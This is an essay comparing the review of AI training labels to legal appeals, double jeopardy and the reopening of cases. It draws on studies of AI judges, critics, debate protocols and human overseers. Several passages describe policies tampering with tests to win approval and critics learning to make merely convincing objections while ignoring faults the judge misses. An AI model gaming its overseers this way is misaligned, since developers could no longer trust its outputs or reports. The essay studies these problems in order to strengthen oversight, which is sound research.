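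Further checks by judges with this bias can't tell a wrong label that the bias favors apart from a label that is correct with no bias present. Suppose the label initially has an 80% chance of being correct, and the bias has a 30% chance of being present. If the label is wrong and the bias is present, a developer who allows for the bias will end up about 90% sure that the label is correct, however many judges she asks. A developer who treats the judges' opinions as independent will approach 100%. Asking for a new label can help if the bias affects labeling differently from checking.

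On a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, follow-up judges supported correct and wrong initial choices at almost the same rate, 68.8% and 68.5%. Their ratio of c to f was about 1, so reversing the initial choice whenever a follow-up judge disagreed would help only if more than about half of the initial choices were wrong. Only 18 of the 98 were. Eighteen errors are a small number from which to estimate how well the judges catch errors, but their ratio would have to be far higher for these reversals to help.

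In another dataset, models rated how relevant a passage was to a search question on a scale from 0 to 3. Here the follow-up judges did support correct labels more often than wrong ones, by 17 percentage points, so their judgments were informative. But the model that supplied replacement labels made more errors than the model that gave the original ones. The researchers trained a rule to decide when to replace a label based on the pattern of earlier judgments. Its error rate was only 0.7 points lower than that of a fixed rule that took the most common label. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.1 to 2.4 points, so there was no clear gain from selective replacement.

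A judge can detect that a label is wrong without knowing the right one. If a rating of 2 on a four-point scale is wrong, three other ratings are possible. Appeals courts that find an error often send the case back for a new decision instead of deciding it themselves. A developer could likewise leave a doubtful label out of the training data or pass it to a better judge.

In a third experiment, a better judge had access to different information. The researchers gave models 40 factual claims, eight of which had wrong initial labels, along with background notes that could be misleading. One claim was that *The Hobbit* did not come out on September 21, 1937. The initial label correctly marked this claim false, but the notes gave the date as September 22. A model that checked the label and a model that supplied a new one both accepted the wrong date. A third model, which searched for its own evidence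 and never saw the notes, restored the correct label.

Neither the adaptive method nor the best sequence of reviews chosen in advance made any errors on the 40 claims, and both had the same cost. Replacing every label with the second model's answer left one error. Access to an independent judge seems to have mattered more here than a flexible order of review.

### When a stronger judge overrules a weaker one

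*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a standard of review for AI judges. JEV is a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability, with no explanation. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 verdicts, compared with about $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6. The paper's system combined the two, keeping JEV's verdict if its confidence was high enough and otherwise having GPT-6 decide the question afresh.

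GPT-6 had to decide 31% of the 1,610 comparisons. The combined system was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. The accuracy gain is small, but replacing every verdict with one from GPT-6, the stronger judge, would have cost more without improving the labels.

JEV's verdicts were much less reliable on harder questions. Li and colleagues had people review disputed items from JudgeBench, a test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, without telling them which judge had given which verdict. The reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 items and with JEV on one. JEV's confidence reflected this weakness reasonably well, and the combined system sent 65% of the JudgeBench comparisons to GPT-6.

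The gap between JEV and GPT-6 depended mainly on whether a judge could reach the verdict just by reading the text or had to work it out. JEV was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, on safety, and on whether supplied evidence supported an answer. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles.

JEV's confidence was a poorer guide to its errors when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. JEV also trailed GPT-6 by 13.5 points on such comparisons. These weaknesses seriously limit its use in catching unseen errors, which often look convincing. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which three inexpensive judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident mistakes, so they would have been little use as reviewers where review was most needed.

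### Disagreements about research

On some questions, even experts disagree so much that it is hard to say who should overrule whom. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards the figure was 49%, so discussion did not make judgments more reliable overall. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, agreement was 68%. It was 83% when the scores also differed by at least 2 points, although only about 20 comparisons met that condition.

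Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people had disagreed:

- In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal.
- In 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work.
- In 23%, they had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations.
- In 21%, they gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility.

Most of the remaining disagreements had unclear or miscellaneous causes. A reviewer can correct a misreading or point to an earlier paper. Different expectations are harder to resolve because, even if one researcher is wrong, nobody can show it until someone runs the experiment. If the researchers value novelty differently, neither has to be wrong.

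AI models did worse than researchers at reviewing such work in a test by Baig and colleagues. The test used 92 comparisons in which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference. Other researchers' scores matched that researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. Most other models were close to the 50% expected by chance. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports a similar weakness on a different test, in which 14 models averaged about 51% on research choices.

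If a reviewer is right 60% of the time, whether the first verdict was right or wrong, then c/f is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Under the condition for reversal, this reviewer's reversals reduce errors only if more than 40% of the first verdicts are wrong. For a reviewer who is right 77% of the time, the threshold is 23%. These calculations treat the researchers' preferences as correct, which nobody has established. A model that disagreed with them for a good reason would lose points.

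### Which labels to review afresh

Fresh review is most justified when the question is what the instructions mean. Suppose labelers disagree about whether an answer is "truthful" if it cites a real court decision that doesn't support its claim. The people who wrote the instructions should settle this without deferring to the labeler who faced it first, because their interpretation will apply to thousands of other verdicts. As in law, fresh review helps keep decisions consistent across cases.

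Fresh review also makes sense for factual questions that take work to answer, if the reviewer has the skill, time or sources that the labeler lacked. A lawyer who has read the cited decision, or a programmer who has run the code, shouldn't defer to a labeler who hasn't. If the reviewer has no such advantage, she should overrule the labeler only when she can identify a definite mistake, such as a missed sentence or a wrong sum.

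The courts' original reason for deferring on facts was that appeals judges don't see the witnesses. That reason rarely applies to labeling, because a reviewer usually sees the same text as the labeler. The remaining reasons to defer to the labeler are cost and the risk of adding errors, and the case for deference weakens as reviewers become more accurate.

Choices about tone, or about how to balance reassurance against caution, call for something like the abuse-of-discretion standard. A reviewer can overturn a choice that ignores the instructions or that nobody could reasonably defend, but should not overturn one merely because she would have chosen differently. If two members of a divided community disagree about what is offensive, neither verdict needs to replace the other.

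Harmless errors occur in labeling too. If a labeler misunderstands one sentence in answer A, but A is still better than B, the verdict can stand. But developers have to be more careful than courts about calling an error harmless, because a reward model can apply a small bias to every new answer.

If the record contains only "A is better than B", the reviewer can't tell whether the labeler misread a fact, misunderstood the instructions or liked A's tone, so she doesn't know which of these standards to apply. Federal trial judges who decide a case without a jury must state their findings of fact and conclusions of law separately. A labeling form could likewise separate accuracy from tone, as Coyne recommends.

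It could also ask for a short reason, as Razeghi suggests. The committee behind the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure explained in 1946 that findings help the appeals court and show later courts exactly what the judge decided. The committee wanted findings to be brief, specific and the judge's own, rather than copied from the winning lawyer's arguments. A labeler who pastes in the model's explanation of why its answer is correct makes the same mistake as a judge who copies those arguments.

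The rest of the record is the verdict's provenance: who gave it, when, under which instructions and with what information. For each verdict, developers should keep both answers in full, the order in which the labeler saw them, the time she spent, the sources she opened and how confident she was. Sources can make a large difference. In one of the *JABER* experiments, a model answered 92.5% of health questions correctly when it received a passage that supported the right answer, and 80% when it received two conflicting passages. But the researchers needed the answer key to choose the helpful passage, which a real reviewer wouldn't have.

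More information can also make a reviewer less accurate. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 comparisons. Seeing the labeler's verdict could have a similar effect. Unlike appeals judges, who always know what the trial judge decided, a reviewer of labels can give her verdict before seeing the labeler's.

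A labeler who doesn't notice an error can still record what she didn't check. A note such as "I did not open the cited decision" gives a reviewer with a law library a reason to look up the decision, even though the answer looks fine and the note doesn't show that the citation is false.

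## Who brings an unseen error forward

When a labeler notes that they did not open a source, the note helps only if someone else opens the source, and reviewers don't have time to open every one. Appeals courts have less searching to do because the losing side brings them the verdicts it considers wrong.

Shavell (1995) used this to explain why legal systems have appeals in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. People in a lawsuit often know whether the court made a mistake. If only the people it wronged appeal, a higher court can correct many mistakes by rehearing a few cases, which may cost less than making every trial more careful. This also explains why the law lets the loser start an appeal instead of leaving the higher court to choose its cases.

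### How a price selects the right cases

What keeps the others from appealing is the cost. Shavell gives the condition in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996):

Rc > c > Rn

Here c is the cost of an appeal, Rc is a litigant's expected gain from appealing if the first court made an error, and Rn is the expected gain if it did not.

Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and winning on appeal is worth $50,000 to each. The appeals court reverses 80% of the wrong decisions it hears and 10% of the correct ones. The expected gain from an appeal is then $40,000 for someone who lost wrongly (Rc) and $5,000 for someone who lost correctly (Rn). If an appeal costs $15,000, only the 100 people who lost wrongly have a reason to bring one.

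| Who appeals | Cases heard | Wrong decisions left | Correct decisions reversed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Everybody | 1,000 | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Only the wronged | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The judges are equally accurate in the last two rows. Rehearing every case increases the number of errors, but most of the errors are removed when only the right tenth of cases is reheard.

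The natural cost of an appeal may be too low or too high for only the wronged to appeal. If it were $3,000, all 1,000 people would appeal, and the state could charge a $12,000 fee to deter those who were not wronged. If it were $45,000, nobody would appeal, and a $30,000 subsidy would get the wronged to appeal again.

Edward Schwartz, the critic Shavell was answering, objected that appeals judges could infer from the appeal itself that the decision was wrong. If only wronged people appeal, the court could reverse every appealed decision without reading the file. But people who were not wronged would then expect to gain $50,000 from appealing instead of $5,000, and all of them would appeal. Appeals separate wronged people from the rest only if the court judges what happened at the trial. For labeling, this means an objection is a good reason to recheck a verdict but not a reason to reverse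 it.

Real appeals are less well selected than those in the model. Shavell (2009), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, reports that about three quarters of American appeals fail. He argues that people appeal too often partly because they don't pay the court's costs or the other side's.

He proposes letting people choose a cheap preliminary review before a full appeal. In his example, an appeal costs everyone involved $100,000 in total, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The preliminary review reveals whether the chance of success is 10% or 90%. A case that starts with less than about a 23% chance then isn't worth reviewing at all, one with more than about 69% should go straight to a full appeal, and those in between should start with the preliminary review. An AI company could likewise check most objections to its labels quickly and have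 the lawyer spend an afternoon only on the promising ones.

Appeals also affect the first judge. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of an appeal leads to better first decisions. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, reply that the effect depends on what the judge cares about. Suppose a labeler minds an uncorrected error as much as losing $10 and being overruled as much as losing $4, and a reviewer catches half of her errors. With review, she minds an error as much as losing $7 on average, instead of $10, so she has less reason to be careful. If she minds being overruled as much as losing $20, the average is $15, and she has more reason to be careful than she would without review.

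### The missing appellant

Shavell's model depends on someone who knows about the error and is harmed by it. In preference training, a wrongful rejection can meet this condition. If a checker rejects a correct sum because of its formatting, the policy loses reward and could produce an argument for the answer. After a wrongful approval, the policy is still the party most likely to have the relevant information, but it has gained from the error.

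Suppose an approved answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. A reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong verdicts she sees and 10% of the correct ones. The policy's expected gain from asking for a review is then:

| Verdict | If the verdict is wrong | If the verdict is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Approval | −0.8 | −0.1 |

A penalty of 0.3 per request works well for rejections, because the policy then gains from contesting a rejection only if it was wrong. No fixed bonus can do the same for approvals. The bonus would have to exceed 0.8 to make the policy report its faulty answers, but reporting a sound answer lowers its reward by only 0.1, so the policy would report every answer.

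Giving the bonus only when the reviewer confirms an error would not encourage reporting unless it also encouraged making errors in order to report them. An unreported error that the labeler misses already earns 1, the same as a sound answer, so reporting it raises the reward only if a faulty answer with a report earns more than 1.

Comparisons don't solve the problem either. When a labeler prefers answer A to answer B, B loses, but the same policy usually generated both answers and has no stake in defending B.

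A legal rule that relies on objections would leave most wrongful approvals in place. *Does It Matter Who Objects?* explains that under American criminal procedure, an injured party who doesn't raise an error in time may lose the right to have it reviewed. The people injured by a wrongful approval are mainly the model's future users, who don't know that the verdict exists, so they can't object to it.

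### Why prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal

American criminal law has a similar gap by design. A convicted defendant can appeal, but prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal, because the Constitution forbids trying a person twice for the same offense. An acquitted defendant may know that the jury was wrong but has every reason not to say so.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *McElrath v. Georgia* (2024) shows how strict the rule is. A man had killed his mother, and a jury found him not guilty of one kind of murder by reason of insanity but guilty of another kind. Georgia's courts thought the two verdicts contradicted each other and set both aside. The Supreme Court held that the acquittal had to stand and that courts may not second-guess the jury's reasons for it.

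According to the Heritage Foundation's *Double Jeopardy*, an acquittal is final even if it has an "egregiously erroneous foundation", as the Supreme Court put it in 1962. There is an exception for a defendant who bribed the court, since he was never really at risk of conviction. Similarly, a policy that was approved because it tampered with the tests was never really at risk of rejection.

*Truth, Error, and Criminal Law*, a book on how well criminal procedure finds the truth, calls this one-sided right of appeal probably the largest source of avoidable error in the judicial system. Other countries let both sides appeal. Chopard and colleagues note that in France, which introduced appeals for the most serious crimes in 2001, either side can now appeal.

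England kept its ban on retrying acquitted people, but the Criminal Justice Act 2003 made an exception. For murder, rape and some other serious crimes, the Court of Appeal can order a second trial if there is "new and compelling" evidence and a retrial is in the interests of justice. The first person convicted under the exception was Billy Dunlop, who had been acquitted of murdering Julie Hogg after two juries failed to agree. He later confessed, when the law still protected him from a second murder trial. Hogg's mother, Ann Ming, campaigned for years to change the law, and Dunlop pleaded guilty in 2006. For his confession to lead to a conviction, someone else needed both the motive and the legal power to use it.

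The usual reasons for protecting acquittals are that convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, and that a government with unlimited attempts could wear down anyone it disliked. An answer in a training set needs no such protection. Wrongful approvals also tend to do more damage in training than wrongful rejections, so developers have good reason to create an opponent to challenge approvals, a role that American law leaves out for acquittals.

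### Paying a critic to object

One candidate is a critic, a second model that looks for faults in the policy's outputs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's test of this idea with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find errors in code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, so that the critic could train on faults whose location was known. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

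The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labelers had rated flawless, and nobody had contested these wrongful approvals. But the critic sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

A critic can gain from exposing a wrongful approval, so Shavell's condition applies again. In the example of 1,000 answers, the labeler approved 800, of which 100 were faulty. Suppose she accepts 60% of valid objections and 10% of invalid ones, and the critic gets 1 point for each objection she accepts. If there is no penalty for objecting, the critic maximizes its expected score by objecting to all 800 answers. The labeler would then correct 60 wrongful approvals but reject 70 sound answers, leaving 110 errors instead of 100. If the critic loses 0.3 points for each objection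 and can recognize the faults, it does best by objecting only to the 100 faulty answers, which leaves 40 errors.

A critic that is unsure should object if it thinks the answer is faulty with a probability q for which

0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) > 0.3

or q > 40%. Developers who worry more about wrongful approvals can lower the cost, which lowers this threshold.

However, the critic earns points for objections that the labeler accepts, whether or not they are true. If she can't recognize a certain kind of fault even when the critic points it out, the critic loses 0.3 points for objecting to it. Training would then teach the critic to ignore those faults and to make objections that sound convincing to her.

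### Debate in front of a weaker judge

Debate lets the policy answer its critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether this improves the verdicts of a judge weaker than the model it judges. One model played both proposer and critic. The proposer wrote an answer, the critic decided whether to agree with it, and both argued their positions. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic.

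The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. All had known solutions, so the researchers could count the judge's mistakes.

| Debater and judge | Task | Errors without critic | Share that were wrongful approvals | Errors with critic | Share that were wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 19.2% | 96% | 8.3% | 100% |
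| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 30.3% | 92% | 19.3% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19.5% | 82% | 12.1% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 18.1% | 75% | 16.9% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.6% | 56% | 22.4% | 67% |

Most of the judges' errors were wrongful approvals. The critic clearly helped in the first three pairs, mainly by reducing such approvals, and made little difference in the other two.

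The error rates cover all answers, so they understate how often judges approved faulty ones. About 26% of the answers from Qwen3.5-122B were faulty. Its judge approved roughly 60% of these when it had no critic and 33% when it had one. Even with a critic, Opus 4.5 approved nearly half of the faulty answers.

Elasky and colleagues found that the pairs where debate helped differed from the rest in two ways. The critic was better at recognizing faulty answers than the judge was alone, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time in consultancy and 31% of the time with a critic present. In one case the critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and approved the answer with 99% confidence.

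The critics also missed between 22% and 53% of the faulty answers, depending on the pair. In the successful pairs, the judge's accuracy was close to the critic's, so the judge missed most of the faulty answers that the critic missed. This is another shared error, which is unsurprising when one model is both proposer and critic. The critics invented objections less often, to about 1% to 5% of the sound answers in four pairs and 16% in the weakest pair.

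The debate added almost nothing beyond the critic's first statement. When the judge saw only the answer and that statement, its verdicts in the successful pairs matched those from the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique therefore gives most of the benefit with less work. Replacing the critic with a second proposer, who gave and defended its own answer, did not help, so the gain came from having a critic and not just from more text.

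Some of the gain from debate also arose because the judge performed poorly without a critic. For the larger Qwen pair, giving the judge simpler instructions reduced the advantage of debate from 14.0 to 7.3 points on a score that weights correct and faulty answers equally. Using a judge as strong as the debaters reduced it to 3.3 points. Both changes improved the judge's performance without a critic. The study measured only the accuracy of the verdicts, and nobody trained a policy on them.

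Debate can also expose errors in the answer key. Elasky and colleagues had earlier found that debate seemed to raise wrongful approvals on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, from 30% when the judge saw only the answer to 90%. They traced this largely to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and last day, so January 1 to 10 should have given ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge's approval counted as wrongful. An automated review using the debates as clues found problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

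### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

A judge can also reject a faulty answer by luck. In the weakest pair, Elasky and colleagues classed 30% to 75% of the correct rejections as lucky, depending on the format, because the judge had not done the work to justify them. For example, a critic might persuade a labeler to reject an answer over a date that is right, when the answer also contains a false citation she never noticed. Her verdict is correct, but the critic has earned a point for a false objection, and she is no better at noticing false citations.

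Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built datasets to separate these abilities in *FindTheFlaws*. They collected long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, and had experts verify the correct ones and mark the errors in the flawed ones. They then tested whether models could tell if a solution was flawed and, if so, identify what was wrong with it.

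Some models were much better at recognizing that a solution was flawed than at identifying the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o did the first about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at the second. For 80% of the flawed solutions to medical questions, the best model named the error that the experts had found, compared with 34% for a clinician working alone.

The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in 40% of them and human experts in 26%. The low human score suggests that experts may disagree about what counts as the problem, and that a critic that reaches correct conclusions for bad reasons would be hard to catch. The models were from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones probably do better, but a developer who counts only correct verdicts would not find out whether they do.

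### When checking makes people more confident

The judges in the debate study were models. People may be harder to help, because they usually see the policy's answer before anyone objects to it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. Half also received research suggestions from the model.

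The participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so they would have done just as well by accepting all of its answers.

People were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value. But many participants took a lack of contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One wrote that the AI's answer had to be correct because nothing had disputed it. Experts thought only 39% of the model's suggestions would have led a non-expert toward the right answer on the questions the model got wrong.

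Giving labelers more time may not fix unseen errors. A labeler who spends 20 minutes on an answer with a false citation may find ten pages that agree with the rest of the answer and approve it more confidently.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. They suspect that on factual questions, people answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. Suppose someone knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses half of the other 60 correctly, for a score of 70. The model scores 75, including 45 of the 60 she doesn't know. If she uses its answers for those 60, they score 85 together, but she catches none of the model's errors on questions she couldn't already answer.

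An opponent might help by pointing out the contradiction that people missed. In a smaller experiment with 192 people and an older model, those who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw one argument for each side were right 73% of the time. The model alone scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues did not test longer debates, and expert judges might resist the bias better. But they knew of no published test in which people judging a leading model did better with an oversight method than by hearing the model argue for its chosen answer.

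### Letting the opponent overrule the human

A critic can't win a dispute if the human judge makes the same mistake every time. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving and Benjamin Hilton of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a debate in which the opponent can overrule the judge on a small share of questions.

The debate is between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Alice tries to show that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. They break the dispute into smaller questions, and a person answers some of these. Bob also chooses a rule R that marks certain questions, with R(x) = 1 if question x is marked. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. The limit is

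Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Here μ is a distribution over questions, which says how often each one comes up, and ε is a small number such as 1%.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. If Alice's argument is a chain that needs five human answers, he can break it by changing one. If she has eleven separate arguments, each based on a different answer, he can break ten of them, but one will still hold.

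Irving and Hilton state that if both sides play perfectly, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors in any ε share of the questions. If the person is wrong on at most that share, the person's real errors are among the sets Bob could have marked, so an argument that survives all such sets doesn't depend on those errors, even though nobody knows where they are. The protocol guards against wrongful approvals but rejects true statements that have only fragile support, whereas American criminal appeals have the opposite bias.

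Writing down Bob's decision for every possible question would be impossible. Irving and Hilton suggest saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking it about each question separately, resetting it each time so that it can't adjust its choices as the debate goes on. The developers can test Cliff on a sample from μ to check that it doesn't mark too many questions. But Cliff has to work out its whole strategy before the debate starts.

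The guarantee depends on knowing ε, and one reader asked how anyone could measure it for questions without known answers. The reply was that a team of experts with plenty of time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it slightly. This would give them about as much error protection as the system can have while still making progress, but they wouldn't know whether it was enough.

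The choice of μ is just as important. A person may be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask. But if debaters learn to steer toward strange questions, half of those they put to her might come from that 1%. Developers could instead define μ by the questions trained debaters ask, which they can observe. They would then have to assume that she is rarely wrong about those questions, perhaps with little experience to support this.

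A small ε can also give Bob too much power. The same reader gave the example of predicting whether a computer program will ever stop. The questions relevant to one program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob could mark every one of them. Similarly, if questions about a particular drug make up less than 1% of μ, Bob could overrule the person on all of them, and Alice could never use her answers to establish a safe dose.

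Irving and Hilton's result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, Bob can mark only sets of questions he can describe efficiently, so he might miss errors scattered in a more complicated pattern.

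## Reopening closed verdicts when new evidence appears

Critics and debaters can expose an error only if one of them can recognize it at the time. Sometimes the evidence appears years later, when a witness admits lying or a laboratory develops a better test. A court may then reopen the case, which means setting aside a closed verdict because of new evidence.

### Grounds and deadlines

American federal courts reopen civil cases mainly under *Rule 60. Relief from a Judgment or Order* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Most of its grounds have a plausible counterpart in labeling:

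| Ground | Deadline | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical mistake | None | The labeler clicked on the wrong answer |
| Mistake or excusable neglect | Reasonable time, at most one year | She misread the instructions |
| New evidence that reasonable diligence would not have uncovered in time | Reasonable time, at most one year | An approved program crashes in use |
| Fraud or misconduct by the other side | Reasonable time, at most one year | The answer contained invented evidence |
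| The judgment is void | Reasonable time | The screen showed her the wrong answer |
| The judgment rests on an earlier one that a court has since reversed | Reasonable time | She relied on an answer key that proved wrong |
| Any other reason that justifies relief | Reasonable time | A problem nobody foresaw |

The Supreme Court has read these limits strictly. In *Kemp v. United States* (2022), it held that "mistake" includes a judge's errors of law, so the one-year deadline applies to them. A trial court had dismissed Kemp's challenge to his sentence as too late. An appeals court agreed that this was wrong, but the dismissal stood because Kemp had waited more than a year to ask for the case to be reopened.

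The last ground in the table has no fixed deadline, but the Court allows it only in "extraordinary circumstances". In *BLOM Bank SAL v. Honickman* (2025), victims of Hamas attacks and their families had sued a bank for helping the attackers. They repeatedly declined to add facts to their complaint, lost, and then asked to reopen the case to add some. The Court refused because they had made a free choice, whereas people who succeed on this ground are usually blameless. One of them was a man who won in 1949 after failing to defend his citizenship while ill, in jail and without a lawyer.

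Even a void judgment can stand if the challenge comes too late. In *Coney Island Auto Parts Unlimited, Inc. v. Burton* (2026), a company said it had never received proper notice of a lawsuit over $50,000 in unpaid invoices. The lower courts found that it had known about the judgment since 2016, but it objected only after a marshal took money from its bank account in 2021. The Supreme Court held that the "reasonable time" limit applied to the company's challenge.

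These deadlines mostly penalize people who knew about a problem and waited. People can't delay reporting an error they haven't seen, so developers have little reason to copy the one-year limit, especially if they reuse a dataset for many years. The requirement that evidence be new is more useful because it prevents a reviewer who dislikes a verdict from repeatedly reopening it with the same argument.

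### Claims of innocence

Criminal courts are also reluctant to reopen cases, even for someone who may be innocent. Texas sentenced Leonel Herrera to death for killing a police officer. Ten years later, he presented sworn statements that his brother, who had since died, was the killer, but he had missed the state's deadline for requesting a new trial.

In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled against Herrera. Capital Punishment in Context's *Herrera v. Collins* explains that the Court held that federal habeas courts exist to prevent unconstitutional imprisonment, not to correct errors of fact. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the Constitution would forbid executing someone who made a "truly persuasive" showing of innocence, but found that Herrera's evidence fell short. *Habeas Corpus-Limited Review for Actual Innocence* (1994) criticizes the Court for not explaining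 what evidence would be enough. The Court suggested that Herrera ask the state for clemency, which it called the traditional "fail safe", but Texas executed him that May.

A prisoner who misses the one-year deadline for challenging a conviction in federal court can still bring the challenge if new evidence of innocence is strong enough. The Supreme Court held this by five votes to four in *McQuiggin v. Perkins* (2013). A Michigan prisoner convicted of murder had three sworn statements implicating the main prosecution witness. He had obtained the last of them in 2002 but didn't go to federal court until 2008. The delay didn't bar his claim, though a court could treat it as a reason to doubt the evidence. He would have to show that, given the new evidence, probably no reasonable juror would convict him. The federal district court had already found that he couldn't, and the Supreme Court saw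 no reason to disagree.

Even a prisoner who passes this test wins only a hearing on a separate constitutional claim, such as that his lawyer was incompetent. A labeling rule on this model would correct an approved falsehood only if the labeler had also received bad instructions. That would make no sense for a training set, where the falsehood alone is reason enough for a correction. Critics think the rule makes little sense for prisoners either. Admirand and Cohen (2016), in *The Fallibility of Finality*, argue that the Supreme Court endangers its legitimacy when it prefers finality to accuracy in death penalty cases.

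The Court's treatment of delay is easier to defend. A developer who receives a complaint about a five-year-old label can ask why it came so late, but the quality of the explanation has no bearing on whether the label is right.

### A commission that investigates

A prisoner may lack the money or access to find new evidence. Since 1997, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) has investigated possible wrongful convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It can send a case back to the appeal court if it sees a "real possibility" that the court will overturn the conviction.

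This test requires the commission to predict what other judges will do. Critics say that makes it too cautious, and often cite Andrew Malkinson, who spent 17 years in prison for a rape he didn't commit. By 2007, scientists had found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing, but the commission twice declined to refer the case. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2023, after further DNA testing.

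In February 2025, the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, provisionally proposed replacing the test. According to the New Law Journal's *Overhaul of CCRC part of wide-ranging changes suggested for appeals* (2025), the commissioner in charge had received persuasive evidence that the test might make investigations too narrow. A former CCRC chair called the proposal a distraction and blamed an "uneven" Court of Appeal, according to The Justice Gap's *Former CCRC chair says problem isn’t controversial referral test*. If he is right, a bolder CCRC would mainly refer more cases that the court would reject.

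AI developers could easily build in the same deference. If they train a model to choose old verdicts for a senior reviewer to re-examine, and reward it whenever she reverses one, it will learn to skip verdicts whose faults she can't recognize, as the critic in the last section did. It would be safer to reward the model for finding verdicts that a more thorough check shows to be wrong.

New evidence about one person can also cast doubt on many verdicts. In November 2026, a court quashed two men's 1972 convictions for attempted theft because a corrupt police officer, Derek Ridgewell, had played a central role in their cases, as the CCRC reports in *Crown Court quashes 1970s convictions involving corrupt police officer*. Ridgewell had gone to prison in 1980, so the authorities had reason to doubt his earlier cases for more than four decades. The University of York's *Researchers call for automatic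 reviews of convictions linked to imprisoned police officers* (2026) describes a proposal to make reviews of such officers' cases compulsory. A developer who learns that a labeler has been copying a chatbot's verdicts should likewise review all of that labeler's work, which is possible only if the records show who gave each verdict.

### What DNA testing revealed

DNA testing gave courts a way to check old verdicts that didn't depend on how confident a witness was or how convincing a confession sounded. In the 1970s, laboratories compared blood groups, which many people share. DNA testing, which reached criminal courts in the late 1980s, can usually show whether a particular person left a stain.

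DNA testing showed how little ordinary appeals had done to find factual errors. In *Judging Innocence* (2008), the law professor Brandon Garrett studied the first 200 people in the United States cleared by DNA testing. Courts had issued written decisions on the earlier appeals of 133 of them, and 14% of that group had won a reversal. The appeals courts had found some legal errors, but they had reversed these innocent people's convictions about as often as those of other prisoners in comparable rape and murder cases.

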